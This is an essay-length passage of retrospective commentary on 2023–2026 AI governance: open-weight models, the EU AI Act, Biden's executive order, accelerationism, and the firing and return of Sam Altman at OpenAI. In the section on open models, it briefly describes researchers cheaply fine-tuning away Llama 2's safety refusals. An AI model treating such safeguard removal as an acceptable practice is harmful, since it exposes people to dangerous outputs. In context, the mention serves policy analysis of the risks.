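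In late 2025, the Hacker News user teleforce returned to the memo and doubted that many companies would run their own models, since few even run their own email servers. Another user, Tepix, replied that a company can host a model separately from its other systems without giving up the cloud. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Sernau was wrong that open models would overtake Google and OpenAI, but right that they would stay close.

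Meta's second version, Llama 2, was free for commercial use, but Robison (2023) explains in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that a company with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected to Meta's use of the term. An open-source licence may not discriminate between users or uses, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

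### Whether open models spread power or danger

Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued bluntly against open models. He said that if AI is going to be extremely powerful, publishing it is "a bad idea", and that this would be obvious to everyone in a few years. Fortune also quotes him admitting that, as a reason for not publishing, safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

A commenter on the Senate hearing argued the opposite, that wide adoption is the best form of public education. The commenter said ChatGPT, Llama and the image generators had shocked people into thinking about AI, and that rules that drove development underground would leave them less prepared. The commenter who had compared AI to medicines was unconvinced, arguing that a team of PhDs can spend weeks working out why a model did something, and the public can hardly do better.

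Both sides have a point. Low-rank adaptation lets a hospital or a hobbyist fit a model to a new purpose for very little money, but it also lets someone remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *BadLlama* (2023) describes how Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A company can withdraw a closed model or block an abusive customer, but it can't recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. The first LLaMA, meant for approved researchers, leaked within about a week.

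How much it matters that users can remove an open model's refusals depends on what the model can do. Removing them from Llama 2 gave people a rude and unreliable assistant, and the gain in freedom was probably worth it. It would not be worth it for a model that could guide a novice through making a virus. Open models trail closed ones by months, so governments that want to keep a dangerous ability from spreading have little time to prepare after it first appears. The open side had the better argument about the models of 2023, but that argument may not hold for every later model.

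Hacker News users were fairly friendly to small open projects, according to *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 2,195 stories, posted between May 2022 and May 2024, that linked to code on GitHub and had an AI term such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT" in the title, along with the 4,476 comments that replied directly to those stories. Two of the researchers labelled 385 stories and 385 comments by hand, and the team used these labels to choose a classifier. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did best, scoring about 0.76 out of 1 on both stories and comments.

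Most stories and comments were neutral, and more were positive than negative throughout the two years. At least 19% of the people posting had contributed to the project they posted. For 163 projects at least six months old, the researchers compared the month before the post with the month after it and found significant increases in stars (GitHub's bookmarks), copies and contributors. They didn't compare these projects with similar ones that nobody posted, so a new release or a mention elsewhere might explain part of the rise.

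The study measures how people responded to a piece of software, which is quite different from measuring their views on open models. In one typical comment, a user thanked the developer of a browser extension that used ChatGPT to summarize articles. Like this extension, many of the projects were open code that depended on OpenAI's closed model. Their developers had reason to fear rules on using such a model, but a licence requirement for training one would not have applied to them.

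### The European AI Act

Some people believed that the European Union was about to ban that kind of project. *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), a widely shared blog article, claimed that the Act would in effect stop small developers from using a company's model through an API (a way for one program to use another). It also claimed that an American who put a model on GitHub would be liable in Europe for releasing it without a licence.

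A Hacker News commenter wrote that the article had confused the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or insurance, with the duties for "foundation models", the large general models on which others build. The commenter said the foundation-model duties were partly meant to help API users. If an insurer uses GPT-4 in its sign-up process, for example, it needs to know the model's typical errors, and OpenAI would have to disclose them. The commenter also wrote that ordinary open-source projects would not count as foundation models, and guessed that only models costing at least tens of millions of dollars would.

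The commenter was right about the confusion but wrong about open source. Parliament's text, adopted on 14 June 2023, defined a foundation model by its broad training data and wide range of uses, with no minimum cost. Article 2(5e) exempted free and open-source components, with the condition that the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". Article 28b required providers of foundation models to manage risks, document the model and register it, even if they gave it away. The blog article was therefore right that open developers had duties, but those duties were not a licence, because nobody had to wait for permission.

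GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) argued more carefully that the Act "risks chilling" open development. GitHub, EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and others asked for lighter duties that reflected how people develop and use a model. An open project could already meet many of the draft's requirements. When Stanford researchers graded ten companies and groups against 12 of them, the open model BLOOM came first, with 36 points out of 48.

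Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, objected to regulating foundation models at all. In a statement that Willison quoted, he compared a model to the programming language C, which governments don't regulate even though people write malicious software in it. He preferred rules on how models are used, as did many Hacker News users. The comparison is weak because a capable model may help someone who doesn't know how to write malicious software, and C doesn't.

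Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. The final law exempts providers of open models from some documentation requirements, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training on that scale cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, so the commenter's guess was wrong about Parliament's draft but predicted the final law's top tier well.

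The Act took effect on 1 August 2024. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) gives a timetable that runs in stages to August 2027. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

### The executive order and Bletchley

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 drew 334 comments in one Hacker News thread. People attacked its reporting rule most. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its plans, its security and the results of its safety tests, but did not have to ask permission. *On the Executive Order*, written after a full reading of the text, concludes that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from the government itself.

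In a follow-up thread, a commenter thought GPT-4 would probably fall under the rule, though outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The same commenter pointed out that graphics chips had become a thousand times faster in ten years, so a fixed limit would catch more and more people. Paul Graham had the same worry, and *Reason* quotes his warning that the government was heading towards regulating "private individuals' computing at an exponential rate".

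The worry was reasonable in principle but remote. A powerful home graphics card of 2023 performs very roughly 10^14 operations a second, so it would take about 32,000 years to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. If chips went on improving a thousandfold each decade, a card made about 15 years later could do it in one year. Another commenter quoted the order's instruction to update the threshold "as needed on a regular basis", and asked why people were "complaining about phantoms".

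Others attacked the order as regulatory capture. Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* called it "a clear case", and Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* quotes Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, making similar charges against the large AI companies. One Hacker News user joked that an agency has to exist before anyone can capture it. On open weights, however, the order only commissioned a study. The Commerce Department published it in July 2024 and advised against restrictions for the time being.

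The summit at Bletchley Park began two days after Biden signed the order. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and several companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* reports that a later White House order offers guidance to companies that build the most advanced models, and argues that lobbyists have spent years trying to use AI laws against open source.

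### The case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, objected to all of this. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023, he argued that AI would increase human abilities and help to solve many of humanity's old problems (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He called extinction risk a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code and doesn't want anything. He divided those who wanted rules into sincere believers and people who stood to profit, and expected the second group to win. In October, he wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Meyer (2023) called the manifesto both political and utopian, despite Andreessen's denials.

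The lives that could be lost by delaying AI are a serious argument against delay. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent ten million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to ten million deaths that AI could have prevented. There are about eight billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800, even ignoring future generations. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk by one percentage point should therefore accept the delay, while someone who thinks there is no risk should refuse any delay. Andreessen's moral argument thus depends on his claim that AI can't be dangerous because it has no desires. That claim is wrong even if AI has no desires, for the reasons that Schneier and not2b gave.

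Hacker News users argued about this in more practical terms in November, in the thread about Altman's firing. One wrote that shipping untested products is "the only known way to develop technology", and another that Google and YouTube had started out with "Beta" labels. A critic answered that an email service can go down for an hour without much harm, but that sending messages to the wrong person is much worse, and that chatbots' faults were more like misdelivered messages. Another user, who was arguing against the accelerationists, was surprised to be taking the conservative side of an argument for the first time.

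### Whether rules would hand China the lead

In the same thread, a commenter cited a *Foreign Affairs* article, co-written by the OpenAI board member Helen Toner, which argued that China was well behind and that regulation would not let it overtake the United States. Another user called this "a big gamble", arguing that regulations last for decades and that China was good at copying, so it did not need to be at the frontier to catch up with a "crippled" United States. Someone else found it strange to assume that a billion people could only copy.

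Toner's critic was right that China's weakness would not last. By late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese. Willison runs one of them, Qwen 3.8, on his laptop. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026). The strongest models overall still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

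But regulation did not cause China's rise, since the United States never introduced the licences that Altman had requested and revoked the reporting rule after 15 months. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have themselves had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many public chatbots. Those rules largely spare research, as many Hacker News users wanted American rules to do, so they don't show how burdensome a licence for training would have been. They do show that a country can require approval before release and still produce models that its rivals download.

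Open publication also helped China more directly than any Western law did. The Beijing company 01.AI used the architecture of Meta's Llama for its Yi model, released in November 2023. Publishing models openly conflicts with keeping a large American lead, but hardly anyone in these threads who wanted both said which they would give up.

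## The firing and return of Sam Altman, 17–22 November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and on Friday 17 November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The directors announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they had lost confidence in him. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours.

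The announcement eventually drew 5,710 points. In *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal*, the user soneca noted that it was already the third most upvoted story in Hacker News history, ahead of the one about Steve Jobs's death. So many people opened the thread that the moderator asked them to read it without logging in, because the site's single-core server process was overloaded.

The thread runs to about 958,000 characters, the length of a long novel. This section samples comments from several parts of it, which is enough to show what people argued but not what most of them believed.

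### What the board controlled

The next day, someone posted "Our structure", the OpenAI page that explained the board's power, but it got only 120 points, according to Plushcap. Commenters worked out much of the structure themselves. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company to raise money, but capped what investors could earn. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13 billion in the company, but the nonprofit controlled the company. Investors had to accept that the mission came before profit. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

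Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists the board's six members: three employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the policy researcher Helen Toner; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley). One commenter reasoned that a majority of six is four, so if Altman and Brockman had opposed the firing, the other four must have supported it, including Sutskever. The commenter then wondered whether only the independent directors had been allowed to vote, but Sutskever and the three independent directors had all supported the firing.

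When three senior researchers resigned on Friday night, the user mirzap predicted that the board would be fired and Altman would return. Chasd00 asked who could fire the board of a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Mirzap replied, "They resign under public pressure, I guess?" Andrewstuart insisted that Microsoft was "really in charge" and that the board and Sutskever would be gone within a month. Jessriedel objected that Microsoft had no seats on the board, and michpoch objected that Microsoft owned part of the company but none of the nonprofit.

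Jessriedel and michpoch were right about the law. A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote its directors out, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. A state attorney general can take a charity's directors to court, but that takes longer than a weekend. However, the board could not make employees stay, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers. Mirzap later conceded that nobody had the legal power to remove the board, but thought that pressure from investors and the public might work just as well.

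### Altman, Y Combinator and the moderators

The users were discussing a man who had once been in charge of the site. According to Fortune (2023), Paul Graham chose Altman, then 28, to run Y Combinator in 2014, and Altman left in 2019 to work full-time at OpenAI. In *Two HN Announcements*, Altman (2015) separated Hacker News from the firm's investment business and promised it editorial independence. The moderator would still report directly to him, but could report to the firm's board of overseers instead. Altman wrote that he didn't plan to be very involved.

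The moderators' policy was to step in less when Y Combinator was the story. Early in 2023 dang qualified this, explaining that they had begun to push down repetitive complaints about the firm's startups, though still less than similar complaints about other companies. In 2026 dang described a story that the site's software had kept off the front page for suspected organized voting. The moderators removed the penalty because the story involved Y Combinator.

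One user couldn't find the November thread on the first three pages, then saw it at the top an hour or two later with almost 3,500 points. The user attributed its absence to flags from other readers and warned against inferring a cover-up. That seems sensible, though outsiders can't check. There is no sign in the thread's score that anyone buried it to protect Altman.

People later cited Altman's departure from Y Combinator when arguing about his character. According to Benzinga, Toner said in 2024 that the firm had fired him and hushed it up. Graham denied it, saying that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, had told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run the firm, and that Altman had agreed. In both accounts the firm's founders raised the subject of his departure, but the accounts differ on whether he had done anything wrong.

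### Friday's guesses

Some people expected a scandal. One commenter was nearly certain of it until Brockman resigned, then reasoned that Brockman was unlikely to ruin his own reputation by siding with a disgraced man. Another replied that people often defend friends who have done terrible things.

By that evening the journalist Kara Swisher had a different explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI*. Her sources said the company's pursuit of profit and speed under Altman had conflicted with a more cautious nonprofit side. One person on Altman's side called the firing a coup, and another called it the right move.

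This explanation combined the complaint that OpenAI was releasing dangerous products too quickly with the complaint that it was neglecting its charitable purpose for the sake of investors. The second complaint could hold even if the products were harmless. A commenter in a later thread asked how a store for customized chatbots, which OpenAI had announced on 6 November, could make it easier for AI to destroy the world. Another user answered that commercial success attracts investment, which intensifies the race between companies and leaves less time for safety work. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any popular AI product.

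In the thread about the firing, users also quoted Jeremy Howard, who thought OpenAI's product event on 6 November had made the mismatch between its mission and its business impossible to ignore. He compared it to the earlier split in which some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic. One user replied that this was an after-the-fact excuse for a power grab, since Anthropic had released a competing chatbot as fast as it could.

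Other commenters thought the board's accusation of dishonesty should be taken literally. Companies usually announce a chief executive's departure in polite, empty phrases. One user suggested that the board had chosen a specific accusation over a vague one for legal reasons, and another replied that it was "exactly the other way around", because a false accusation of lying invites a lawsuit. The directors could have avoided that risk by citing a difference of vision, so they probably believed what they wrote.

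Several people suspected a hidden financial interest because they doubted that Altman ran OpenAI without owning shares. Someone else thought the affair might be a personal feud wrapped in "a pretty bow" of talk about safety and nonprofits.

### Whether the board was doing its job

The board's critics thought its members were hostile to the technology they were supposed to oversee. One wrote that the outcome would benefit society about as much as putting Greenpeace in charge of developing nuclear power, and complained that people who believed in runaway AI had been wrong for years. Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and gives a lot of attention to extinction risk.

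The Greenpeace comparison is weak because Greenpeace wants nuclear power stations closed, while Sutskever had spent years building OpenAI's models. Emmett Shear, who became interim chief executive two days after the firing, wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling the models.

The board's defenders said that it was the job of nonprofit directors to dismiss a chief executive who endangered the mission. One wrote that if the directors had been appointed to do this, the outcome was "a feature not a bug". Another argued that OpenAI did not need to chase customers, since it could do research and leave the products to Microsoft. The usual objection was that donations were unlikely ever to cover the cost of computing.

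That disagreement came up again in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted under cross-examination that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Her answer makes sense if the mission is to make AI safe whoever builds it, but is harder to defend if OpenAI has to build the most capable systems itself.

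One user in the first thread was surprised to see "overwhelming support for Altman", given how the site's users had treated his Senate testimony and Worldcoin, his project to scan people's irises. That was one user's impression, but the change of sympathy is easy to understand, because Altman had wanted the government to license powerful models in May and by November was a founder whose board had fired him without giving details.

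### The weekend

The three researchers' resignations made the board look weaker. The user suziemanul wrote that two of them, Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, would be extremely hard to replace. But Cthalupa pointed out that nobody knew whether the three had left to follow Altman or to get away from the drama.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. He called it a "breakdown in communication". His statement counted against both the predictions of a scandal and the theory that the board had stopped something dangerous.

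Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday, negotiating his return. The executives wanted the directors to resign. The directors refused and told staff that Altman's lack of transparency had made it impossible to supervise the company. They replaced Murati with Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch and former part-time partner at Y Combinator. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

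Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Two days earlier on Hacker News, toomuchtodo had suggested almost exactly this, with Altman reporting to Nadella. LightMachine had asked why Altman would accept when he could easily raise money for his own company.

People in the thread about Microsoft's offer noticed that it extended to Altman's "colleagues", which they took as an invitation to OpenAI's staff to quit. One commenter wrote Nadella a to-do list for what they called an "acquassination": hire Altman's team, slowly starve OpenAI of computing power, stop competitors from rescuing it, and collect the money. Another thought Nadella was panicking because he had bet billions on a partnership that turned out to depend on one man. Either way, Microsoft could now offer the staff jobs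 without a seat on OpenAI's board.

### The staff letter

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 of roughly 770 employees signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the firing and now wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it (Fortune, 2023).

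The letter is strong evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but weaker evidence that he had been honest. A commenter in the first thread had already argued that people might resign because they liked Altman or disliked a new boss, whether or not the accusations were true. Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been planning a share sale that valued it at more than $80 billion, and the company's collapse would have made their shares worth far less. Campbell later testified that she understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

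Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quoted the letter's most damaging line about the board, in which employees wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner had made the remark. Many users thought it was mad, and one compared the idea to trying to stop the atomic bomb by having a single laboratory give up.

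Others read OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. One commenter asked how OpenAI could keep this promise after accepting billions from investors who expected a return.

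Given that promise in the charter, Toner's statement was a defensible description of a nonprofit's duties, but it was a poor reason to let OpenAI collapse that week. The directors did approach Anthropic about a merger, but the talks failed. Most of the staff were preparing to continue the same work under Altman at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

### Toner's paper and Altman's return

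On Tuesday *The New York Times* reported that Altman had reprimanded Toner for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and that he had discussed removing her from the board. Some Hacker News users sympathized with him. They pointed out that American regulators were investigating OpenAI, and said any chief executive would be annoyed if a director praised a competitor. Others replied that a chief executive works for the board, so he had no right to tell a director what she could publish.

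The most influential comment was by Gwern Branwen, who wrote the story about a neural network that users had discussed earlier. Willison (2023) quoted the comment on his blog. Branwen argued that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. Her departure would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors.

Removing Toner would have given Altman a majority only if Sutskever was on his side. The board would have shrunk from six members to five, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have outvoted D'Angelo and McCauley three to two. Sutskever instead joined the independent directors, giving them four votes out of six. They would have had only three if he changed his mind again, which gives a good reason for firing Altman so hastily. Another user remarked that this doesn't explain why the directors handled everything else so badly,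 which seemed more likely to be due to inexperience.

Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) lists the new board as former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Mirzap's prediction had come true in five days. Andrewstuart was right that Sutskever and most of the old board would go, but D'Angelo stayed and Microsoft did not take control. When Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement a week later, Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat.

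### What has come out since

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the report. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

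Toner gave more detail that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures and lied to other directors while trying to remove her from the board. She also said he had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI described his ownership as a temporary arrangement. Her account partly supports the commenters who had suspected an undisclosed interest, but it does not prove that he was enriching himself.

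Sutskever's testimony is the most revealing because he built much of the case against Altman. In a deposition in October 2025, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. At the trial he said he had been weighing his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Branwen may therefore be right that the quarrel over Toner set off the firing, but it was not the whole cause.

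Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, and he admitted in the deposition that he had relied on second-hand information. But Murati has since made the accusation herself, testifying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She had signed the letter demanding his return, so the commenter who warned against treating loyalty as proof of innocence was right. In texts from the crisis shown to the jury, Altman asked her whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

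McCauley described a "culture of lying" under Altman and gave the launch of GPT-4 Turbo as an example. She said he had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department thought the model could skip an internal safety review. Altman denied the broader charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board." He called his firing an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026).

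These witnesses had reasons to be unfair. Musk owned a competing AI company, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Sutskever and Murati had also founded rival companies by then. Still, the accusation of dishonesty now has the best support of the explanations offered in November 2023, since several people who worked closely with Altman have made it under oath. Very little evidence supports the idea that the board had stopped a dangerous new model. The directors' accounts mention safety mainly as something they believed Altman had misled them about, which is consistent with Shear's statement and the lawyers' findings.

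The board had grounds to fire Altman, as its defenders argued, but its critics were right that it handled the firing badly. The directors had dozens of pages of accusations and showed none of them to the staff. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, so he misjudged the group whose support the board most needed.

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the company's shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so the nonprofit's board still has the legal means to replace the people who run OpenAI.
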